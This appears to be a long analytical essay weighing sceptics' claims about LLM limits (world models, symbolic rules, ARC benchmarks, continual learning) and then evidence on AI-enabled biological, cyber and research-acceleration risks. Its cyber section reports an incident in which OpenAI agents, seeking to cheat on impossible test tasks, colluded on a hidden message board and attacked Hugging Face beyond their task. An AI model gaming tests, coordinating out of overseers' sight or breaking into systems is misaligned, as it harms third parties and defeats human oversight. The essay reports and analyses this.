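3. Training reduces the distance between the predicted *z* and the real one. The encoder could cheat by giving every image the same *z*, so the training method also penalises representations that bunch together.
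4. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for the actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to it. It carries out the first part of the plan, looks again and makes a new plan.

A JEPA model can plan faster because it doesn't have to generate images of the future. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one such model takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes.

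*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several such models so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below and sets subgoals for it. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18 percent of the time with one level and 73 percent with three. The higher levels kept track of the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which matters little for planning a route. But a fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63 percent, and three levels did badly at pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

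JEPA models are also subject to the compounding errors that LeCun criticizes in LLMs. They predict several steps ahead by feeding their own predictions back in as input, and Zhang and colleagues cite the accumulation of error as one reason for adding levels.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has produced little else so far. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) singles out the October paper *H-JEPA* because all five of its authors list AMI as an affiliation, whereas most of the team's earlier papers were tied to previous employers such as Meta. *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that LeCun told the BBC in July that AMI would refine its model until the end of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. By mid-November, AMI had announced no product, model or benchmark result. FutureSearch gave it a 15 percent chance of beating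 the best LLM-based systems on a recognised test before 2028.

AMI is less than a year old and does basic research, so it can hardly be blamed for having no product. But its own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, describes world models and LLMs as complementary, which is a bigger problem for LeCun's claim that LLMs are a dead end.

### Counting a child's bytes

LeCun's best-known argument compares text with what a child sees. IT之家 sets out his arithmetic. Nearly all public text comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 trillion bytes, or roughly 10¹⁴. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 million bytes per second:

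16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

(The Decoder gives the rate as 20 million bytes per second, which would make the total ten times larger than the one LeCun states.)

The two totals are about equal, so comparing them does not show that text provides too little data. LeCun must also assume that a byte of visual data is as informative as a byte of text, or that vision provides information text can't.

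Raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn from data. Raw high-definition video takes about 1.5 billion bits per second, yet a streaming service can send it at about 5 million with little visible loss, because each frame is nearly the same as the last. Text is less redundant. Under the corrected scaling law, an ideal predictor would need about 2.6 bits per token, roughly a ninth of the 24 bits in LeCun's three bytes. The comparison is rough, since the retina compresses the signal before it reaches the optic nerve. LeCun could also answer that repetition helps a learner, because only regular events can be predicted, but his argument would then no longer rest on the quantity of data.

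People born blind are a more serious problem for this argument. They receive none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, yet they learn to speak, reason and find their way around. Human-level intelligence therefore doesn't require visual data on that scale. But blind children do touch things, move about and talk with other people, so their case leaves open whether a mind needs some physical contact with the world.

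Training a machine on as much video as a child sees also does not give it a child's abilities. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained JEPA models at Meta on 15,022 hours of robot video, close to the child's 16,000 waking hours, using an encoder already trained on other video. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, picked up an object and put it in the right place in 27 percent of its attempts with a real robot arm. Much of the video shows the same events from several cameras, and a child chooses what to look at and touch. Those differences may matter more than the number of bytes.

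### Do networks form world models?

LeCun says that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions. Researchers can test whether predicting symbols can produce a world model by training a network on a small world that they fully understand.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, later known as Othello-GPT, on 20 million sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The training data contained only the names of squares, not the board or the rules, which put the transformer in much the same position as the octopus. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 percent. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of the board from the transformer's internal numbers, and the probe got only 1.7 percent of the squares wrong. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the transformer predicted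 moves that were legal in that position, which showed that it had formed a model of the board and was using it to predict moves.

In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

Accurate predictions do not always come from an accurate world model, though. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on New York taxi routes. It gave valid directions almost every time, but its accuracy fell to 67 percent when they closed 1 percent of the streets, because the map implied by its routes contained streets that do not exist. In 2025 Vafa's team trained another transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions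 did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and they implied a different law for each sample of solar systems.

The orbit model study is the best evidence against Guerzhoy's optimism about the octopus. He recounts how astronomers once added epicycles, circles moving on other circles, to make a wrong theory fit their observations. The orbit model seems to have settled on something similar, so training does not reliably find the simplest theory. The study does not establish a general limit, though, because the Othello network did find the right structure.

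The evidence from models trained on natural language is also mixed. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map word representations in language models onto representations in vision models accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text. Language models must therefore have learned something about how visible things resemble one another. But FutureSearch describes an October 2026 paper in which a JEPA model with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times its size. If that result holds up on measures developed outside the paper, text is a possible but slow way to learn about the visible world.

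### What robots can do

The sceptics' best evidence comes from robotics. "We still don't have a robot that can do what a cat can do", LeCun said in India, according to Hindustan Times. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

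A teenager who learns to drive in a few hours has already spent some 16 years moving among objects, so those hours are only a small part of the experience the teenager draws on. LeCun can accept this, because he thinks people acquire a world model during those years. Developers of self-driving cars have collected far more driving data than any teenager could, but their systems still learn to drive much more slowly.

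Systems built on LLMs have nevertheless improved at physical tasks. FutureSearch reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon recently scored 87 percent on ERQA, a benchmark of reasoning about the physical world. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics benchmark run in simulation.

The RoboDojo score bears more directly on LeCun's claim, because controlling a robot well depends on anticipating what its movements will do. A system that could not predict the effects of its actions probably would not score that high. But a simulator is easier to work in than a real kitchen, and 64.9 percent is far below the reliability people would want in a robot that handles glasses.

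World models built to LeCun's design do not yet clearly outperform rival designs. On a real robot arm, the largest RoboJEPA model grasped an object in 67 percent of attempts and lifted one in 50 percent. A rival called π0.5, which takes its instructions in words, succeeded in 5 percent of attempts at grasping and none at lifting, but in 53 percent at picking up and placing an object, about twice RoboJEPA's rate. Zholus and colleagues caution against a direct comparison, because their model received a picture of the goal and the rival had extra training on data from the same type of robot. They also found that no version of RoboJEPA could push an object toward a target in simulation until its training had used about 10²² operations. Small children learn to push things around with far less practice than either design has needed.

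## Symbols, abstraction and continual learning

Some sceptics think present AI systems lack cognitive abilities that a body would not supply, such as following abstract rules, handling new kinds of problem or continuing to learn from experience.

### Rules with variables

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that people think partly with rules that contain variables. The rule f(x) = x, which returns the input unchanged, works for any x, including one that nobody has seen before. A classical computer program follows it perfectly because it treats x as a symbol that can stand for anything. Marcus thought the neural networks of the time learned only links between particular inputs and outputs.

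He described his evidence to Leah Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*. In 1998 he trained small networks to return binary numbers unchanged, using only even numbers as examples. The networks returned some new even numbers correctly but systematically failed on odd ones. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1, so every example had ended in 0. Given 1011 (eleven), such a network tends to return 1010 (ten).

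The examples alone do not show that ten is the wrong answer. "Return the number" and "return the number with its last binary digit set to 0" give the same result for every even number, so which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias. These networks had separate weights for each digit, so learning to copy the first digit did not help them copy the last. A network that used the same weights for every digit would have copied the last one too.

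Transformers use the same weights at every position in a text. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic found that transformers learn circuits they called induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The circuits work even on random sequences of tokens. A network can therefore learn at least one rule with a variable without anyone building it in. But copying is an easy rule, and Marcus told Hoffmann that modern networks still break down on problems far from their training data. He wants "neurosymbolic" hybrids, in which neural networks recognise patterns and classical AI does the deliberate reasoning.

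### Is Claude Code a hybrid?

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the code runs to over 512,000 lines. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argued that the code proved Anthropic had built a neurosymbolic system and vindicated his book. He pointed to 3,167 lines of conventional code with 486 branch points, which he compared to the work of AI's founders. He also argued that whenever a model runs a program, it relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the task.

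He has a good case that the model does not work alone. Greyling's *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI* describes the model as one function call inside a much larger body of software, which manages its context, permissions and recovery from errors. The tool-use experiments described earlier also showed that exact programs make a real difference to what agents can do.

But the code that Marcus singled out mostly manages how the agent runs. According to NineTwoThree, a software company, it includes the loop that keeps the agent running and the code that handles interruptions. Web browsers contain plenty of similar code, and people don't call them symbolic AI. The network still has to find the bug and work out how to fix it, which is the deliberate reasoning that Marcus wanted to give to classical AI.

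Marcus also uses the label "neurosymbolic" so broadly that it is hard to see what would count against him. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he claimed DeepSeek's R1 model as a partial success for neurosymbolic AI because a rule-based program checked some of its answers during training. By that standard, nearly every reasoning model is a hybrid. If using tools is enough to make an LLM a hybrid, then hybrids are not new, because LLMs have used tools since at least WebGPT in 2021, as a post collected by Backlist points out. WebGPT could not do what Claude Code does, so tool use cannot explain the whole improvement.

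Researchers could test the two explanations by trying weaker and stronger models with the same surrounding software, then keeping the model fixed and reducing the software to a bare loop that runs the model's commands. Marcus would be right about the cause if performance depended mainly on the software. If it depended mainly on the model, the better explanation would be that a network had learned to reason and use a computer.

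Either way, a lack of symbols no longer limits agents in the way his original argument implied. Developers supplied part of what was missing by connecting models to code interpreters, and networks learned another part themselves.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that most tests measure the wrong thing. A chess program is very skilled, but it may owe its skill to its programmers or to millions of practice games. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a given level of skill, his formula comes to roughly this, averaged over many tasks:

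intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The top line measures how much the task differs from what the system has already seen. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same score, the one that needed ten examples is more intelligent than the one that needed a million. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his complaint that the race to build larger models made it harder to distinguish memorised skill from the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

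Chollet built a test called ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which every puzzle has its own rule. A puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares, each next to the grid it turns into. In one puzzle, any area completely enclosed by green lines on a black background turns yellow. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid with different shapes and sizes.

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The human results in the table come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the early AI scores from Chollet as quoted by Willison (2024), and the latest figures from ARC Prize's *Results*.

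| Test | People | Earlier AI scores | Best AI score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% (two testers) | GPT-3, 2020: 0%; GPT-4o, 2024: 5%; o3, December 2024: 75.7% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% on average | Best contest entry, 2025: 24%; GPT-5.2 with added software: 75% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | March 2026: 0.26%; Claude Opus 5, July: 30.2%; GPT-6, September: 99.95% | 100% |

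The 60 percent average and the GPT-5.2 result come from The Decoder's article *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The 100 percent human score on ARC-AGI-3 means that people can solve every game, not that each person solves all of them.

The results on ARC-AGI-1 support Chollet's diagnosis. Developers increased the scale of training enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, yet the score rose by only five points. It jumped once OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering. Chollet called this a surprising and important increase in ability, although OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a cost of $2,680 for 100 puzzles, or about $27 each, and o3 needed 172 times as much computation to reach 87.5 percent. The winner of the 2025 contest spent 20 cents per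 puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2, but solved far fewer.

AI solved ARC-AGI-3 much faster. The organisers had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. People were still far cheaper to test. Astra's run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, while human players received about $13 per game before bonuses.

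Astra's games also bear on Marcus's claim. While playing, it kept notes in a compact notation it had made up, recording for example the turn number, the player's coordinates and which way the player was facing. Marcus can reasonably say that this shows how useful symbols are, but here a network invented them. Astra also reached 99.9 percent without running code. The organisers let it write and run programs only in a separate set-up, where it built a small library of tools for each game.

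Astra scored 62.7 percent in the set-up that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8 percent in July, probably under similar conditions. This comparison is close to the first half of the experiment that would settle the argument about Claude Code, and it is evidence for crediting the model rather than the software. The second half gives more support to the software's role, because Astra's score rose to 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

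A perfect score does not make Astra as intelligent as a person by Chollet's definition. Counting moves measures only the experience gained inside a game, whereas his formula also counts what the system learned beforehand, which for Astra includes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Outsiders also don't know how many similar puzzles developers use in training, and the leaderboard gives some reason for suspicion. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.8 percent. A model can evidently do well on one kind of new problem without being good at new problems in general.

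ARC Prize has said since launching ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Still, a sceptic who says that LLMs cannot work out unfamiliar rules now needs to name a kind of rule that the best models cannot work out. Training models to reason at length supplied much of the missing ability, but how far that ability extends is an open question.

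### Why models stop learning

Astra forgets the games unless somebody saves its notes. Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, so a user's correction changes the current conversation but not the weights. When a chatbot remembers a user's name a week later, software around the model has stored the name and added it to the prompt.

Freezing a model's weights has practical advantages. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist. Serving everyone from the same weights is also cheaper. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, calculates that a large model may need to generate over 2,400 texts at once to make full use of its chips. A person with a private set of weights might pay more than 100 times as much for the same work.

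The main obstacle to continual learning is that training a network on new lessons damages what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly outputs 2 for the inputs (1, 1). A developer then trains it only to output 3 for (1, 0). Training raises w₁ to 3, which gives the right answer for (1, 0), but the output for (1, 1) is now 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, but training on (1, 0) alone never finds them, because the second input is 0 and w₂ therefore has no effect on the output.

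In a large network, millions of lessons share the same weights. *TFGN* (2026) gives an example of a model that responds to English prose with Chinese characters after training on Chinese text. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites experiments in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

### The case from Patel and Sutton

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to see LLMs' failure to learn from experience as a major obstacle after spending over 100 hours trying to get them to help with his show (*Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, 2025). They were passable at rewriting transcripts and choosing clips on the first day but did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and learning what he liked. Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they improve in this way, and he estimated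 that if AI progress stopped, the models of 2025 would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

He compares today's methods to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next student reads notes on what went wrong before trying for the first time. No beginner will play well just from reading the notes, however good they become.

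Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further. In an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he argued that LLMs learn what people say in a situation but should instead learn what happens after an action. In his view, nothing a model says is right or wrong without a goal, so the model cannot detect during a conversation that it needs to change. Sutton expects a system that learns constantly from its own experience to make LLMs obsolete. He does not side with Marcus, however. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* warned researchers against building human knowledge into AI, partly because he had watched symbolic AI fail.

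Patel objected to Sutton that reinforcement learning gives LLMs goals. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where a model can calculate the consequences of each step, but not for the physical world, where it has to discover them. ARC-AGI-3 weakens his position, since its players have to discover what unfamiliar actions do, and Astra adapted to its games while its weights stayed the same. In the set-up with programming tools, Astra also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. But the games are short and simple, so they don't answer Patel's question of whether an AI video editor would know a channel's audience after six months as well as a human editor would.

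### Notes in place of learning

Developers work around frozen weights in several ways. They give models context windows of a million tokens or more, so a whole project can fit into one session. They let agents save notes and search them later. For small changes, they can add a few extra weights and train only those. For large changes, they train the whole model further on a mixture of old and new text. Training on such a mixture would have prevented the damage in the two-weight network above, but this method requires keeping the old data.

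Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks these methods will be enough. Transformer reports that he expects scaling up present systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *When Memories Get Good* similarly argues that context and stored memories can replace changes to a model's weights for most practical purposes.

Astra's scores offer some support to both sides. It reached 99.9 percent without learning anything permanently, but only 62.7 percent when it had to rely on its own notes, much as Patel would predict. He had noticed that Claude Code sometimes undid a hard-won improvement after summarising a session, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement. But his saxophone example is the worst case for written notes, since playing an instrument depends on muscle control that nobody can put into words. An accountant's notes, by contrast, can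 include worked examples, checklists and programs.

Some claims about what frozen models cannot do already look wrong. In April 2026, the investment firm a16z said in *Why we need continual learning* that there was a strong argument that models must update their weights after release to solve some problems, such as novel mathematics. Models have since proved a series of open conjectures, so original mathematics does not require such updates, unless developers secretly let the weights change during the work.

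Park (2026), in *Position*, argues on different grounds that present models lack a necessary kind of memory. The hippocampus lets people remember an event after experiencing it once, while habits form slowly through repetition. Park compares LLM training to habit formation and concludes that training alone cannot produce long-term planning or symbolic reasoning. The comparison fits a model's weights well, but a model can use a fact in its context after a single mention. Park replies that a model can produce correct reasoning by following learned rules without understanding, like someone working an abacus. That may be true, but if a model can reason correctly this way, the missing memory doesn't clearly limit what it can do.

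### Learning in the weights

Researchers are making progress on reducing forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of it to the numbers a network uses to score each possible next token. When a model trains on Korean text, every step slightly lowers the scores of tokens absent from that text. Protecting these numbers during training removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters, while repairing them afterwards recovered less than 5 percent.

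Google Research published a more ambitious method in October 2026, which Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes:

1. While the model is in use, it holds new information in a fast, temporary memory.
2. During a scheduled "sleep", it stops taking input and transfers the information to unused weights, so that it doesn't overwrite older knowledge.
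3. It clears the temporary memory for reuse.
4. It generates practice examples that mix different subjects, selects the useful ones and trains on them.

When the model learned to translate new languages one after another, it lost almost nothing of the earlier ones, while ordinary further training caused forgetting. The method has not yet appeared in a product. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that an earlier design from the same group probably just made models forget a little less. To meet Liu's own, much higher standard, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

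Models have also begun to edit their own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights changed some of them and raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Continual learning requires gains to build on one another, but these did not, because every session started from the original weights.

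Sutton himself thinks forgetting is "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he proposes giving each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change with each new example, and regularly adding fresh random units that can learn new things. His co-founder Javed says the method could work for LLMs, though developers would have to train them from scratch. If so, the lack of continual learning does not make LLMs a dead end, because developers could add it.

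Continual learning has not arrived yet. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but that December Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported that the models businesses use still need the same guidance repeatedly, like new employees. The founders it interviewed are selling a remedy, and even their chief scientist attributes the problem mainly to how companies design and deploy AI, not necessarily to a limit of the networks. Patel is less optimistic than Douglas but also expects a solution, and in 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

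## From limits on intelligence to limits on danger

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread to computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. It could not learn, reason or understand anything. An AI system that cannot retain what it learns or tidy a kitchen may also be able to do serious harm.

A sceptic who argues that AI is not dangerous because it lacks X needs to show that the harm in question requires X and that nobody else will supply it. People who misuse AI have their own hands, judgement and goals, so the AI does not need everything the harm requires. The strength of the inference therefore depends on the harm, and it is much more plausible for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

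### Hands-on skill in biology

Someone can follow a written recipe for meringue and still fail, because the recipe doesn't convey what properly beaten egg whites look like. Skill of this kind, which people learn by practising or watching others, is called tacit knowledge, and laboratory biology depends heavily on it. Sceptics argue that an LLM can pass on only what text can convey, and so cannot enable an untrained person to produce a dangerous virus, however many exam questions it answers correctly.

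OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote multiple-choice questions that people can normally answer only if they have tried the work or know specialists in the field. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), all the models tested beat 63 percent, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent.

Models have done even better at working out why an experiment went wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, first saw one outperform experts at this in mid-2024. By late 2025, every leading model it tested outperformed the experts, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the best scored almost 90 percent higher than they did. Models had also overtaken experts on questions that included photographs from the laboratory.

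So LLMs can acquire much supposedly unwritten knowledge. But if someone can write down a question and its correct answer, that knowledge was never wholly tacit. A person can also know why the cells died without having the skill to keep them alive.

AI helps novices with the parts of biology that they can do at a desk. AISI found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with a group that had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The LLMs often did better alone than when novices used them.

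### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of the tacit-knowledge argument, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading LLMs of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests (77 people). For eight weeks they worked without guidance on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

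Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that LLMs multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. LLMs may have helped a little or not at all, but they probably did not make novices three times as likely to succeed.

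The result surprised most specialists. Before it came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, as they recount in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
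|---|---|---|
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics were right that answering questions about laboratory work is different from enabling someone to do it, since anyone who had read only the test scores would have made the same mistake as the virologists.

It is less clear whether tacit knowledge explains the failures. Without AI, 55 percent of participants managed to grow human cells, which demands clean technique and a trained eye and seemed to be the task where tacit knowledge would matter most. With LLMs, 69 percent managed it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Far fewer people in either group managed to assemble DNA, a task for which the models often recommended the wrong materials. That is a failure of explicit knowledge, which better models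 could correct. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any LLM, as one would expect if people need to see the work done.

The trial also covered only one summer, and a co-author points out in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants may have been slow to learn to use AI well, and 40 percent of those with LLMs never uploaded an image. The co-author still concludes that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

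The forecasters changed their views on the danger much less than their views on novices. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028 (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, they raised the estimate only to 0.7 percent. They evidently thought most of the risk did not depend on whether AI could train novices.

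The tacit-knowledge argument does not apply to trained biologists, who already have the hands-on skill and could use AI for the parts that experts find hard. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before. It adds that laboratories may one day automate the physical work as well, in which case novices would no longer need the hands-on skill. METR's post says that trials with expert teams address some of the gravest risks but will be much harder to run than trials with novices.

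### Cyberattacks from start to finish

A cyberattack does not require a physical body, but models seemed to lack the ability to complete a long one. In December 2025, AISI reported that models "still struggle" with realistic challenges that require success at several stages. In one simulated network, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom completed the other two.

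That limit did not last. AISI had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. AISI reported that in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in six out of ten attempts, and that it also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three out of ten. The US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, completed the first simulation once in ten attempts.

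A one-in-ten success rate would be too low for a product, but it may be enough for a criminal. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten different networks would have a 65 percent chance of getting through at least one. But the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. In a defended network, a failed attempt may also alert someone.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

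OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, agents given these tasks discovered that they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents eventually joined an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and one agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI scored the test, and they knew that the attack was outside their task.

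METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential details from their report. They used AI agents to read most of the very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. But the main facts do not depend on fine judgements about what the agents in the transcripts were thinking.

The incident refutes the claim that present systems cannot carry out an attack on a real target. It also weakens the idea that AI will stay harmless in this field because it lacks other ingredients. The agents managed without bodies, and they could build on several days of work without continual learning because newcomers could catch up by reading the board.

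### Why more flaws have not meant mass exploitation

AI appears to have helped people find many more software flaws, but the share that attackers are known to have exploited has not risen. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that people had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4 percent of the year's flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* gives the same figure for the first half of the year, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier.

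This is good evidence that finding a flaw is far from enough to do harm with it. Attackers need only a few ways in, and they have limited time and staff. Defenders can also repair a flaw once somebody reports it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity says that for now frontier AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than help attackers find flaws first.

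But a steady share of a growing total means more exploited flaws. At 1.4 percent, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, whereas VulnCheck counted only 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year. Attackers also seem to be getting faster, since the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026.

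VulnCheck also reports that attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3 percent) of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. The count covers flaws that somebody chose to disclose. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has every reason to keep it secret, so the figure is weak evidence of what AI can do for criminals.

### Can AI speed up AI research?

Companies worry about automated AI research because it could make AI improve faster than people can test or regulate it. Much of a researcher's time goes into writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, so automating that work could speed up progress dangerously even if, as sceptics may argue, LLMs lack the originality of a good scientist.

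OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) set out the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported on the progress of the company's agents. In October, they completed without help an estimated 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Across tasks more generally, they succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

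Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these tasks are not a random sample of their work. The 46 percent overstates the agents' abilities if researchers keep back tasks they expect the agents to fail. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the figure understates the progress since March.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress that October, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt. Both companies' figures can be right, because helping with many tasks need not speed up the whole very much. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

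1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster, and even instant coding would raise that to just 1.7, because the rest of the time is spent on work such as waiting for experiments to run and deciding what to try next. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, is one of the better arguments for expecting gradual progress. It stops helping the sceptic once AI can do nearly all of the work, because the limit depends on the share that AI can't speed up.

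The evidence from other sources is mixed. METR estimates that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that progress there has accelerated, though the speedup may not all come from AI doing research. Google DeepMind's account has also shifted. In an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's Pachocki is worried enough to want the industry to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

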